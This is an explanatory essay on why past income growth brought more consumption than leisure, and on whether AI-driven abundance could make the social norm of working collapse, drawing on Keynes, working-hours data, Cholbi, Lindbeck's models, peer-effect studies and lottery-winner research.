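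Living longer would not add hours to any particular day, so a woman who expects to live for millennia still couldn't attend her brother's wedding and her daughter's concert on the same evening. But she would lose little by putting off learning Portuguese for a century, whereas a person of seventy may have to choose between Portuguese and the piano. Long lives would make time less scarce for anything that can wait, which probably includes most of what people now regret never doing.

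Bostrom has suggested that very long-lived people could instead have plenty of time and run short of new things to do with it. He told Johnathan Bi in a 2025 interview that they might not want to solve all the eternal questions of philosophy at once, and might prefer to save some, like bottles of a rare champagne, so as to have interesting things to discover hundreds or thousands of years later. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity", he said. The Economist illustrates the problem with Peer, an immortal character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who escapes boredom by engineering new passions for himself and ends up preferring to think about table legs.

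Competition might keep people short of time even when goods are plentiful. However productive machines became, land would stay scarce, and so would positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than others. The Economist cites Fred Hirsch, an economist who argued in the 1970s that as people get richer, more of their desires are for positional goods and they spend more time competing for them. Two amateur chess players who both want to be the best in their city can always use another hour of practice, because each has to keep up with the other. Such rivalry could fill almost any amount of free time without making anyone better off on the whole, unless the players enjoy the practice for its own sake.

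Other people's attention would stay scarce too, because it consists of their time. If everyone is awake for sixteen hours a day, people can receive at most sixteen hours of one-to-one attention on average, and anyone who gets more leaves less for others. Cowen is already acting on a version of this idea. He expects physical presence to matter more as AI gets better at supplying ideas, and since the release of GPT-4 he has written fewer books and made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before.

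How scarce attention becomes will depend on whether people accept substitutes for it. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, told Bostrom that a friend of his would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI system, but no longer felt that way about all her friends. He found this a little frightening, because next year she might prefer the AI system to him too. If most people stopped preferring human company to an AI system's, they could have as much company as they liked without taking up anyone's time.

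## Why past growth brought more consumption than leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and suggested that people might then work fifteen hours a week. Incomes have grown roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen far less than he suggested.

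### What Keynes expected

Keynes was writing at the start of the Great Depression, when such riches must have seemed remote, but his forecast required only steady growth. Income that grows by 1.4% a year quadruples in a century, and at 2.1% it grows eightfold. Keynes illustrated compound interest with the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share, and he calculated that at 3¼% a year this sum would have grown to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held in foreign investments in his own day.

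Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting those needs would raise them above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought people could soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes".

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week partly as a remedy for too much leisure. He thought that habits bred over countless generations would leave people discontented without some work, so society should share out whatever was left, and three hours a day would be "quite enough". He dreaded the age of leisure because people had been trained "to strive and not to enjoy". As evidence, he pointed to the rich of his own time who had independent incomes and no duties or ties. He thought most of them had failed to find a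 good use for their freedom. He recommended "mild preparations", including experiments in the arts of life, an idea close to Bostrom's proposal for a leisure culture.

Keynes was much more willing than Bostrom to predict that norms would change. He wrote that there would be "great changes in the code of morals" once accumulating wealth mattered less to society. Some people would still chase money, but others would no longer have to applaud them. He thought society praised avarice because it helped to build up capital, and could stop once capital was plentiful. But for at least another hundred years, he added, people would have to keep pretending that avarice was good, so his moral forecast doesn't fall due until 2030 at the earliest. He also gave no figure to check it against, which makes it harder to test than his forecast about working hours.

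### What happened to incomes and hours

According to an essay in Project Syndicate, average living standards have risen four or five times since 1930, though most people have gained less. Tim Harford called Keynes "half right" in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision* (2015), because people are better off but have not taken the gains as free time.

The longest comparable records of working time come from Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, who collected figures for fourteen countries from 1870 to 2000. In 1929, full-time workers outside farming worked 47 hours a week in Britain and 48 in the United States. In 2000, British men worked 42 hours and British women about 39. Annual hours fell further than weekly hours, because people also gained holidays:

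| Country | Annual hours, 1870 | 1929 | 2000 | Fall, 1929–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,257 | 1,653 | 27% |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 1,878 | 19% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 1,463 | 31% |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 1,443 | 34% |

Full-time workers' hours fell somewhat less than these figures suggest, because the figures for 1870 and 1929 cover full-time production workers, while those for 2000 cover everyone with a job, including the many part-timers. For Denmark in 2000, the two methods give results 161 hours apart. Even so, working fifteen hours a week for 48 weeks would be 720 hours a year, about half of what the French and Germans worked.

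Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people now work "maybe 25% less" than when Keynes wrote, which is about right for annual hours. He added that people had also taken some of their gains as longer education and retirement. Figures on hours per worker exclude both, so the table leaves out some of the leisure growth has brought.

Keynes had some reason to expect a steeper fall. The British working week had shrunk from 56 hours in 1913 to 47 in 1929. At that pace, it would have reached fifteen hours in about 1986. But the years around the First World War were unusual. As Huberman and Minns describe, more European workers gained the vote, unions grew, and the new International Labour Organization promoted an eight-hour day. Wealth made shorter weeks possible, but politics was probably a large part of why so much of the reduction came at once.

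Countries have also chosen quite different working hours at the same level of income. The United States reached an income of about $5,000 a head (in 1990 dollars) in 1910, when Americans worked about 2,900 hours a year. France reached it in 1950, when the French worked 2,045. The comparison is rough, because the forty years between brought new labour laws and machines, but it shows that income alone does not determine how much people work.

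Comparisons across countries still support Keynes on the direction of change. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2017) found that adults in poor countries work substantially more hours on average than adults in rich ones. This is true of both men and women, at every age and level of education. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, by the same economists, modelled both the heavier taxes on work in rich countries and the effect of higher income on the desire for leisure, and concluded that income explained more of the difference.

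### Income and substitution effects

A rise in hourly pay gives people a reason to work more and a reason to work less. Each hour off now costs more in lost pay, which encourages them to work more. Economists call this the *substitution effect*. The rise also makes them richer, so they can afford more time off, which is the *income effect*. A simple formula describes the balance between the two:

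hours = k × wage^(−e)

k sets the starting level and e measures how strongly hours respond to wages. If the two effects cancel, e is 0 and hours never change. If e is 1, someone whose wage doubles halves their hours and earns the same as before. Between 0 and 1, people take part of the gain as leisure and the rest as goods.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, estimated e from long-run data for developed countries. Output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year, while hours worked have fallen by roughly 0.4% a year. If wages keep pace with output per hour, hours fall by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in wages, so e is about 0.2. People have in effect taken a fifth of their productivity growth as leisure and four-fifths as consumption.

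Suppose wages rise eightfold. With e at 0.2, hours are multiplied by 8^(−0.2), or about 0.66. A 48-hour week falls by about a third, to 32 hours, and weekly income rises to 5.3 times its old level. To get from 48 hours to 15, e has to satisfy

8^(−e) = 15 ÷ 48

which gives e ≈ 0.56. Keynes's forecast therefore needed a response nearly three times as strong as the historical one. With hours falling by 0.4% a year from 1930, the fifteen-hour week would arrive in about 2220.

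This calculation is a little unfair to Keynes because it takes "eight times better off" to mean eight times the hourly wage. If he meant eight times the income, someone working only fifteen hours a week would need about 26 times the old wage, and e would have to be only 0.36, which is still well above the observed value.

The value of e depends on how quickly an extra dollar becomes worth less to someone as her income rises. In the earlier example about the value of time, an extra dollar was worth 1 ÷ income. If a worker who lives on her wages has her hourly pay doubled, each dollar is worth half as much to her at the same hours. An hour's pay is therefore worth the same to her as before, and she has no reason to change her hours. For hours to fall, a dollar has to lose more than half its worth when income doubles. Boppart and Krusell showed that hours can keep falling for generations while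 tastes of this kind stay the same. People could work less than their great-grandparents without thinking any differently about work, so even a large fall in hours would be weak evidence that attitudes had changed.

The value of e varies by period and place. For men between 1870 and 1900, Huberman and Minns found that a 10% higher wage went with a working week about 1% shorter, so e was about 0.1. In the United States after 1950, average hours per adult did not fall as the country grew richer. Boppart and Krusell explain that workers each worked fewer hours, but a much larger share of adults, especially women, took jobs.

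### Why people kept working

At eight times the 1930 wage, a worker could earn a 1930 income in six hours a week, or two and a half times that income in fifteen. Almost nobody has chosen to work so little, and economists have suggested several reasons.

One reason is that the things people could buy kept changing. Two and a half times a 1930 income would be attractive if shops sold only what they sold in 1930, but much less so to someone who also wanted foreign holidays, a computer and modern dentistry. As in Trammell's example of the Mongolian economist who could not foresee cars and phones, new goods stop extra money from losing its appeal. The list of absolute needs can also grow, though Keynes wrote as if it were fairly fixed. A phone can become close to a necessity without any rivalry between neighbours, once employers, banks and schools assume that everyone has one.

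The Project Syndicate essay puts more of the blame on advertisers, who it says teach people to look for meaning in shopping. It is hard to tell how much of people's desire to consume comes from advertising and how much from the goods themselves.

Bostrom emphasises rivalry. He told Clearer Thinking that "greed has triumphed over sloth", and that much of the extra spending has gone on positional goods. In his example, one billionaire has a 200-metre yacht and a rival builds one of 210 metres, so the first has to add 20 metres to get ahead again, and this could go on indefinitely.

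The same thing can happen with ordinary goods. Suppose a hundred families want one of the ten houses nearest a good school, and each works five more hours a week to raise its bid. The houses become more expensive, but still only ten families get one. All hundred would have more free time if they agreed to stop, but a family that stopped alone would lose its chance of a house. Hirsch expected such goods to take up a growing share of spending. The Economist reports that Bostrom regards some such competition as a failure of co-ordination.

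If rivalry causes long hours, people should gain from rules that cut everyone's hours together. European governments have required paid holidays, which cut hours in this way. In 2000, Germans had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans had 20, and Huberman and Minns calculate that holidays explain 45% of the gap in annual hours between the two countries. But governments may have passed these laws simply because voters liked holidays, so the laws are not good evidence that rivalry caused the long hours.

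Keynes had already said that the desire for superiority might be insatiable. If Bostrom is right, Keynes underestimated how much of people's spending this desire would drive. Bostrom doesn't say how large that share is. Much of what people have bought since 1930, such as washing machines and better medicine, is useful whether or not the neighbours have it.

Unequal gains may also have kept working hours up. If the rich receive most of the growth, average income can rise a great deal while the typical worker has little extra income to trade for free time. Boppart and Krusell suggest this as one reason American hours stopped falling, since median wages there have hardly grown for decades. But unequal growth cannot be the main reason everywhere, because the people who gained most have not cut their hours. Although better-paid workers work less than others in most countries, Bick and colleagues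 found that in the richest countries they work as much or more. Basu (2024) writes that the wealthy now work more than ever while the poor work less.

High earners may work long hours because the rewards are large, as Harford's title suggests. A lawyer who cut her week from sixty hours to fifteen would probably lose much more than three-quarters of her pay, because she would also lose her chance of becoming a partner. The substitution effect would therefore be stronger than one calculated from her hourly rate. It should be strongest where pay is most unequal, but the historical evidence is mixed. Huberman and Minns found that before 1913, greater inequality went with longer hours in the United States and Canada, but with shorter hours in Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy.

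The lawyer's case also shows that employees can rarely choose their hours. Employers mostly offer full-time jobs, partly because training someone costs the same whether they work fifteen hours a week or forty. Hours have therefore depended on workers' power as well as their wishes. In 1880, voter turnout was about 20% in the Netherlands and 65% in France. Huberman and Minns estimate that the Dutch working week would have been about two hours shorter if turnout had matched France's, although the statistical link is weak. They also found that stronger unions were associated with shorter weeks after 1970.

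Workers have sometimes rejected shorter weeks, though. During the Depression some American firms offered four-day weeks, but workers chose the usual five and a half days. By 1938 the average American working week had fallen to about 37 hours as employers spread the available work around, and the French week had fallen to 39 hours after the government cut it by law. By 1950 the American week was back up to 42 hours and the French week to 45. Huberman and Minns argue that in the United States, Canada and Australia all workers wanted higher pay and fewer wanted shorter hours, so collective decisions favoured pay.

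Some people also work because they enjoy it. Keynes allowed for this when he set aside three hours a day for work, but that may be too little for people with interesting jobs. Data on working hours can't show how many people work for enjoyment, because a surgeon who loves operating and one who is paying off a mortgage may work the same sixty-hour week.

Research cited by Sharif and colleagues suggests that being busy can also raise a person's standing by signaling that they are in demand. Huberman and Minns mention the related idea that long hours have become a positional good, because people think they bring advantages over others besides the extra income. They add that such influences are hard to identify in the data.

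### Income that does not come from wages

Since 1930, average incomes have risen to several times their old level, and people have used most of their greater productivity to buy more rather than to work less. This is strong evidence against the idea that wealth alone makes people stop wanting to earn. Another doubling of wages would probably have a similar effect.

People got richer mainly because an hour of work paid more, which also meant that taking an hour off required giving up more pay. This incentive to work is called the substitution effect. It would not apply to the income in Bostrom's argument, which comes from a share of the machines' output and which people would receive whether or not they worked.

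The earlier rule, that the value of an hour is daily income divided by daily free hours, shows how large the difference could be. Take a woman who is awake for sixteen hours a day and whose only income is a wage of $20 an hour. If she works eight hours, she earns $160 and has eight free hours. She then values an hour at $20, which equals her wage, so she has no reason to work more or less. If her wage rises eightfold, to $160 an hour, she still works eight hours and earns $1,280 a day.

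If her wage instead stays at $20 and she receives $320 a day in dividends, she stops working. Without work she has $320 and sixteen free hours, and she values an hour of free time at $20, so even one hour of work would bring her no net gain. Her $320 is a quarter of the income at which she still worked full days on the higher wage. If AI cut her wage to $5, a dividend of $80 a day, half of what she used to earn, would be enough to make her stop.

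The rule is too simple to predict how many hours anyone works, and it leaves out other reasons for keeping a job. Some of those reasons would weaken in Bostrom's scenario. Being busy could hardly show that employers were competing for someone's skills if machines had removed the demand for human labour. The billionaires would still want longer yachts, but they could not pay for them by working more. Enjoyment of work depends much less on the wage, and a woman who liked her job might keep doing it unpaid if an employer let her.

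## How abundance could weaken the expectation that people work

A dividend of $320 a day was enough to make the woman in the last example stop working, but nobody in that example cared whether she worked. A real person in her position might keep her job because her family and neighbours would think less of her without one. Whether abundance would change their minds depends on why they expect people to work.

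One explanation of the work norm is that it stops people from living off the labour of others. Another is that people come to approve of whatever they cannot avoid. Abundance should weaken the norm on either explanation, but under different conditions.

### Living off other people's work

When ten people farm together and one stays in bed, the other nine have to grow that person's food as well as their own. This gives them a reason to disapprove, and their disapproval helps them if it gets the tenth person to work.

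In *The Duty to Work* (2018), the philosopher Michael Cholbi sets out the moral case for expecting people to work as an argument from fair play. People in an economy produce more than they need, trade the surplus, and together pay for things like roads and police. Anyone who takes a share of the results without making a fair contribution is freeloading. Cholbi cites the political theorist Stuart White, who compares freeloaders to thieves and says they treat workers as tools.

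Cholbi accepts the argument for the sake of discussion but points out that it holds only if a person's work does others more good than harm and the worker gets a decent return. He argues that many jobs in rich countries fail at least one of these conditions, so most people there have no duty to work even now.

Abundance would undermine the argument in a simpler way. If machines grow the food, the person in bed costs the others nothing.

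However, this depends on who pays. If nurses and electricians still have to work, and the government taxes their wages to support everyone else, they have the same complaint as the nine farmers. If the fair-play explanation is right, disapproval should fade only once the income of people without jobs comes from machines. Even then, the owners of the machines might call everyone else freeloaders. But they could hardly complain that others don't work, since they would be living on what they own rather than their own labour.

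In *Raising Children to Work Hard*, Lindbeck and Nyberg modelled parents who love their children and would support them if they were poor. Children who know this may make less effort to earn a living, and their parents can't credibly threaten to cut them off. But parents can bring their children up to feel bad about not supporting themselves. The model predicts that generous social insurance gives parents less reason to do this, and Lindbeck and Nyberg found empirical support for that prediction. A universal income from machines would presumably weaken the motive further, although the effect would appear only once the children had grown up.

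The fair-play explanation doesn't easily account for how people view pointless jobs. In a British survey that Cholbi cites in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018), 37% of workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. Yet people rarely treat someone with a useless job as a freeloader, and they may well think more of him than of someone without a job. Perhaps they treat having a job as a rough sign of contributing because they can't easily check what anyone's work achieves. They could keep doing so out of habit even after having a job no longer indicated contribution. They may also admire effort for its own sake, and machines wouldn't change that.

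### Approving of what people cannot avoid

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fable of the fox to explain what he called *adaptive preferences*, which people form to fit the options they have. The fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. As Cholbi points out, the fox is sensible to walk away. His mistake is to change his opinion of the grapes, because he has learned nothing about how they taste.

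Cholbi thinks the desire to work came about in much the same way. Because nearly everyone has needed a job, people decided that a life without one, which they couldn't have, would be bad. Bostrom briefly expresses the same idea in his remark to Levy about society's "rationalizations" for unwanted work. Cholbi counts a preference as adaptive only if people formed it under unjust conditions, and he argues that today's labour markets are unjust enough to qualify. A prediction about norms can leave out the injustice and rely only on the fact that people could not avoid work.

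Cholbi compares what people think of work in general with what they think of their own jobs, and concludes that their approval of work does not come from their experience of it. A 2008 survey asked American workers about six aspects of their jobs, including hours, income and health benefits. Fewer than half were very satisfied with any one of them, but 51% were satisfied with their jobs as a whole. In a later survey by the RAND Corporation, two-thirds of workers often worked at high speed or to tight deadlines, while four in five found their work meaningful in some way.

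This is fairly weak evidence. The two figures in the first survey are hard to compare because "very satisfied" is a stricter standard than "satisfied". People can also value something as a whole while disliking much of what it involves day to day, as many parents of small children do.

Psychologists have found more direct signs that people approve of what they cannot escape. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji coined the term *system justification* for the tendency to defend existing social arrangements as fair, even among people who fare badly under them. In experiments that Kristin Laurin and colleagues published in 2010, people who had read that it would become harder to leave their country were more willing to defend how it was run. If being unable to leave makes people more approving, they should become less approving once they can leave. But reading an article in a laboratory is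 very different from needing a job for a lifetime, so the effect may not carry over to work.

On this explanation, approval of work should fade once people can avoid it, but Cholbi gives a reason to think money alone would not be enough. He says most people find life without work "unthinkable", meaning they know some people live that way but do not see it as a possibility for themselves. They might still feel this way if they received a large dividend. He wants governments to help people "un-adapt" by shortening the working week, lowering the retirement age, paying benefits without requiring work and making schools less about careers. This is close to Bostrom's proposal for a leisure culture, and it suggests that Cholbi doesn't expect the old attitude to disappear by itself.

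The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a government taxed workers to pay everyone an income. If people approve of work only because they cannot avoid it, their approval should fade once the income makes work avoidable. On the fair-play explanation, disapproval of people who don't work should grow, because workers would now be supporting them. In Bostrom's scenario, neither reason for the norm remains, because nobody needs a job and nobody lives off another person's labour. In the years leading up to it, only the first reason might disappear, because work could become avoidable while some people still lived off others' labour.

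If people can't find jobs at all, they might decide that they never wanted one, as in the fable of the sour grapes. Unemployed people today mostly don't seem to do this. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people without jobs and finds that losing a job involuntarily harms life satisfaction and mental health more than the lost income can explain. It also reports that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, when others no longer expect them to work, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. This suggests that the norm of working causes part of the distress, and that people don't easily persuade themselves to abandon that norm while everyone around them has a job.

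### How a norm could collapse suddenly

If the people who disapprove of not working are themselves workers, fewer people will disapprove as more stop working. In *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999) built a model around this idea, assuming that living off one's own work is a social norm that people feel more strongly when more of the population follows it. People in the model decide whether to work and also vote on how much tax workers should pay to support everyone else. Society can end up with either a taxpaying majority that keeps taxes low or a majority on benefits that keeps them high.

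A simplified version without the voting is enough to show how the norm could break down. Let each person's private gain from quitting be the value they put on the free time, minus the pay and enjoyment they would lose, in dollars a day. The gain is negative for anyone who would rather keep the job. Quitting also has a social cost:

cost of disapproval = 30 × (1 − x)

The disapproval a person faces for quitting work depends on x, the share of people already out of work. When everyone works, a person would pay $30 a day to avoid that disapproval. The amount falls to $15 when half have stopped working and to zero when everyone has. A person quits if their private gain from quitting is greater than this amount.

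Suppose first that private gains from quitting are spread evenly from −$10 to $10. Half of all people would like to quit if nobody minded, but everyone works, because even the keenest would gain only $10 and lose $30.

Now suppose people start to receive an income from machines. Their pay matters less to them, so everyone's private gain from quitting rises by $15, to between $5 and $25. Everyone would now rather quit if nobody minded. But even the person keenest to quit would gain only $25 and face a cost of $30, so everyone keeps working.

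If everyone had already stopped working, though, there would be no disapproval and nobody would go back. Everyone working and nobody working are both stable outcomes, and the tipping point between them is x = 0.5, when half of all people are out of work. The cost of disapproval is then $15, and exactly half of people have a private gain above that. If 40% are out of work, the cost is $18 and only 35% want to stay out. As people return to work, the cost rises and more follow, until everyone is working again. If 60% are out, the cost is $12 and 65% want to be out, so more people stop working until nobody works.

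If private gains rise by another $10, they run from $15 to $35. A quarter of people now gain more than the $30 cost of quitting, so they quit even though everyone else is still working. That lowers the cost to $22.50, which brings the share out of work to 62.5%. The cost then drops to $11.25, which is less than anyone's gain, so the rest quit too.

The average gain can therefore rise from 0 to 20 without anyone leaving work, but a slightly larger gain makes everyone leave. Someone who measured the norm before the collapse would find it at full strength and might conclude that wealth had no effect on it. This is one way to reconcile Bostrom's premise with the long history of people continuing to work as incomes rose. It also makes the premise harder to test, because a norm that abundance never weakened would look the same until then. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by asking people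 whether they would quit if nobody minded, since the answers should change long before anyone's behaviour does.

The maximum cost of $30 could also fall. If people stopped resenting those who don't work, or stopped praising work because they no longer had to do it, the maximum might drop to $20. With gains ranging from $5 to $25, a quarter of people would then quit at once, and the rest would follow.

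Whether a sudden collapse occurs depends on how much people's private gains differ. In the examples so far, these gains cover a range of $20. Each extra percentage point of people out of work lowers the cost of quitting by 30 cents, which is enough for another 1.5% of the population to quit, so each round of quitting causes a larger one. If gains instead cover a range of $60, say from −24 to 36, the same 30 cents leads only another 0.5% to quit. A tenth of people quit at once, a few more follow each time the cost falls, and the process stops with a fifth out of work. Further increases in abundance would then move people out of work gradually. The outcome depends on whether each person who quits leads, on average, more or fewer than one other person to quit.

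When the number is above one, a temporary shock can have permanent effects. With gains from 5 to 25, a recession that put 60% of people out of work would push society past the tipping point, and few would want their jobs back when it ended. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2002), in *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, similarly showed that if the norm adjusts slowly to the number of people on benefits, a temporary change in unemployment could have a lasting effect on that number. They also found that voters choose less generous benefits if the norm weakens as more people claim them. Voters who worried that the norm would collapse might therefore resist a universal income, even if they could afford one.

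People in the simplified model choose to quit, but in Bostrom's main scenario most of them lose their jobs to machines. Someone who sees a neighbour get laid off and look for work has not seen anyone break the norm that people should work. Layoffs may therefore weaken the norm much less than the same number of people quitting would, or may not weaken it at all for those who could still find work. Chan and colleagues expect work norms to persist in the short term, and also where AI displaces only some workers. If nobody could find a job, the norm might lapse without the contagion in the model.

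### Whether people copy one another

The norm can collapse in this way only if seeing other people stop working makes it easier to stop. Nobody has observed this across a whole society, but economists have studied whether people copy one another's shorter absences from work.

Dahl, Løken and Mogstad (2013), in *Peer Effects in Program Participation*, used a change in Norwegian law that came close to an experiment. The law gave fathers four weeks of paid leave that the mother could not use, but only if the child was born after 1 April 1993. The government announced the date less than nine months ahead, so parents had little chance to plan around it. The share of fathers taking leave jumped from about 3% to 35%.

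The researchers then looked at these fathers' colleagues and brothers who had their first child later. All of these men could take the new leave, whether or not the first father had been eligible, so if they took it more often when he had been, his example was probably the reason. Colleagues of eligible fathers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to take leave than colleagues of fathers who had just missed out. Eligibility had raised the first fathers' own use of leave by about 32 points, so a father who took leave because of the law raised a colleague's chance of taking it by about 11 points. He raised a brother's chance by 15 points.

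The effect may also have built up as one father influenced the next. After adjusting for the fading of each example's influence over time, Dahl and colleagues estimated that having an eligible first father raised take-up by 2.6 percentage points for the next father in the firm, 3.7 points for the one after him and 6 points for the one after that. More than half of the 6-point effect came through the fathers in between. The model depends on this kind of spread, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the basic effect, because without the adjustment for fading, the differences between successive fathers were small enough to be due to chance.

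In *Peer effects at work on parental leave*, Diallo and Lange applied the same design to a similar 2006 reform in Quebec. They found a smaller effect among male colleagues than in Norway, of 3 to 6 points depending on how long they followed the men. Their results also differed from the Norwegian ones in statistical significance.

Fathers may have copied their colleagues because they learned something, without any change in what people thought they ought to do. Dahl and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation. They doubt that men were learning how to apply, since the system was simple and well known, and think men were more likely learning how an employer would treat someone who took leave. The effect was about 23 points when the first father was probably a senior manager and about 9 points when he was not. It was close to zero in firms where the average worker had stayed ten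 years or more, perhaps because men there had less reason to worry about their jobs.

The effects of information and norms are hard to separate here because some of what fathers learned was about the norm. A Norwegian government report from 1995 suggested that men avoided leave partly for fear of "deviating from the usual pattern in the workplace". A man who sees that nobody thinks less of a colleague for taking leave learns that disapproval is weaker than he feared. But he also learns that his boss won't hold leave against him, which wouldn't matter to someone leaving work for good.

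Sick leave in Sweden is closer to the model because it involves living on benefits instead of a wage. In 2001, workers in the municipality of Jokkmokk took an average of 38.9 days of paid sick leave, while those in Mullsjö took 13.3, under the same national rules. In *Sickness Absence and Local Benefit Cultures*, Lindbeck, Palme and Persson (2016) examined whether people were adjusting to what was normal among their neighbours. They used records of absences longer than two weeks among Sweden's employees aged 18 to 64 from 1996 to 2002, and compared changes in each person's sick leave with changes in the average for the neighbourhood, which typically contained a few hundred workers.

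When average absence in a neighbourhood rose by one day a year, an individual's absence rose by about 0.19 days. Because the extra absence then influences others in turn, the total effect of any initial change is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.19) = 1.23

times as large. A policy that would otherwise raise absence by 1% raises it by 1.23% once people have responded to one another.

The influence seems to have been stronger between people with closer ties. When absence among native Swedes in a neighbourhood was one day higher, immigrants living there took about 0.4 days more. For immigrants from other Nordic countries, who probably mixed more with Swedes, the estimates were about 0.56 to 0.79 days. The influence also appeared to work mainly in one direction. People who moved to areas with more sick leave took more themselves, but those who moved to areas with less hardly changed. If the work norm works the same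 way, people may pick up a relaxed attitude from their neighbours more easily than a strict one. But the loosening is not permanent, since average sick leave in Sweden fell by two-thirds between 2002 and 2010.

The Norwegian study gives some reason to doubt that neighbours influenced each other's sick leave in Sweden. Dahl and colleagues also looked at the two nearest households on each side of a father, and later at whole streets, and found that neighbours had no influence on whether men took paternity leave. Swedish neighbours may have shared something else, such as a doctor who readily signed sick notes. To guard against this, the Swedish researchers made a second set of estimates using the share of private-sector workers in each neighbourhood, since private employees take less sick leave. These estimates were higher, at about 0.28 to 0.36. But the method works only if changes in that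 share had no other connection with people's sick leave, which is hard to verify.

The Swedish researchers also tried to separate the effect of norms from that of information. They looked at people who had used sick pay before and so presumably knew how it worked. If these people still copied their neighbours, norms would be the more likely explanation. The researchers found evidence of such copying with one method and no clear effect with another. They doubt that the distinction makes much sense in this case. Someone who hears that the local doctors are generous with certificates has learned a fact, but may also start to feel that taking sick leave is acceptable.

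The figure of 0.19 is far below the rate in the tipping example, where each percentage point of people out of work persuaded another 1.5% to quit. At the Swedish rate, if 10% of people quit for their own reasons, the total would reach only about 12.3%. On this evidence, people seem to influence one another, but much too weakly for a norm to collapse. The researchers got an estimate above one when they compared levels of absence instead of changes. They rejected it, partly because such strong influence would leave no stable level of absence, and partly because comparing levels makes it harder to rule out other differences between neighbourhoods.

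Even if the estimate of 0.19 is correct, it might not hold in a much richer society. The response to weaker disapproval depends on how many people are close to quitting, and that number could be small today. Suppose most people's private gains from quitting lie near the average, with fewer at either extreme. While nearly everyone works, only the few with unusually large gains are close to quitting, so a slight fall in disapproval leads hardly anyone to quit. As abundance raises everyone's gains, the large group in the middle moves closer to quitting, and the same fall in disapproval would lead many more to do so. Sick leave is also a mild departure from the norm, because people who take it claim to be too ill to work, rather than claiming that there is nothing wrong with stopping.

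## What people do when they do not need to work

A large lottery prize allows a much bigger departure from the work norm than a few extra days of sick leave, since the winner may never need a job again. Lottery winners are also unusually good research subjects because chance decides how much each of them gets. If people who win a lot go on to work less than similar people who win a little, the money is almost certainly the reason.

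Most lottery winners keep working. But a prize frees one person from needing to work, while their friends and neighbours still have to earn a living and expect others to do the same. Aristocrats and other groups that lived without jobs often looked down on people who worked for pay.

### The Google DeepMind review

The widest survey of the evidence on how people fare without ordinary jobs is the September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind. They compared unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who live on a partner's income, and citizens of the Gulf states, many of whom have had well-paid government jobs.

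The researchers searched databases, followed up citations, and gave most weight to studies that tracked people for years or used natural experiments such as factory closures. They did not follow the fixed protocol of a systematic review, and they say their choice of studies reflects their own judgement. Most of the evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies. They left out people who save hard to retire early, and poorer societies where many adults have long been without formal jobs. They studied wellbeing rather than attitudes to work. A finding that people can be happy without a job supports Bostrom's proposal for a leisure culture, but it doesn't show that anyone's view of work would change.

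The review's main finding is that how people fare after they stop working depends heavily on whether they chose to stop. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% felt much the same afterwards, a quarter felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5% steadily improved. But between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and they fare more like the unemployed. In another study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than all other mothers, including those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

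Older people seem to benefit from volunteering for as little as an hour a week, and to gain little more beyond two hours. If that held for everyone, a leisure culture would not need to fill forty hours a week with substitutes for work. But healthier and more sociable people may be more likely to volunteer, so some of the apparent benefit may not come from volunteering.

### Lottery winners

In several studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies. In that American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which is plenty to retire on. The overall average implies that those who stopped had won around $20 million on average, so the size of the prize seems to matter.

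Winners were more likely to stay in their jobs if they found them rewarding or had high work centrality, meaning that work was a large part of their identity. Older winners were more likely to retire. Many of the Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours instead of quitting, which would not show up in a count of people who still have jobs.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used records on about 200,000 working-age Swedish lottery players to measure how wealth affects how much people work. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, and they may also differ in how much they like to work, so the researchers compared only people who had the same chance of each prize. In one savings lottery, 1,509 people won one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw, and luck alone determined its size.

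A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by roughly 5.5% of average earnings. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, a fall of 4%, and their chance of working at all dropped by two percentage points. The change was almost immediate and lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to switch employers or occupations, and their spouses cut back less than the winners did.

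In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found a much larger response in the United States. They used tax records for 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery between 1999 and 2016. These records don't show who entered which draw, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings moved together until the first group won. In the following year, the earlier winners' wages fell by about 10%.

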